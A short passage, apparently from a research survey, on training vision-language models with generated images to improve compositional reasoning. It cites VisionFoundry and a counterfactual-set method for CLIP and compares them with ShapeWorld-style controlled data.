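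Researchers now also use generated pictures for training. *VisionFoundry* (2026) does so because ordinary collections may not systematically cover the combinations a model needs. But a generator trained on web data may draw rare combinations poorly. *A Visual Leap in CLIP Compositionality Reasoning through Generation of Counterfactual Sets* (2025) avoids part of this problem by generating the objects separately and then arranging them by rule, which restores some of the control that ShapeWorld gave experimenters.
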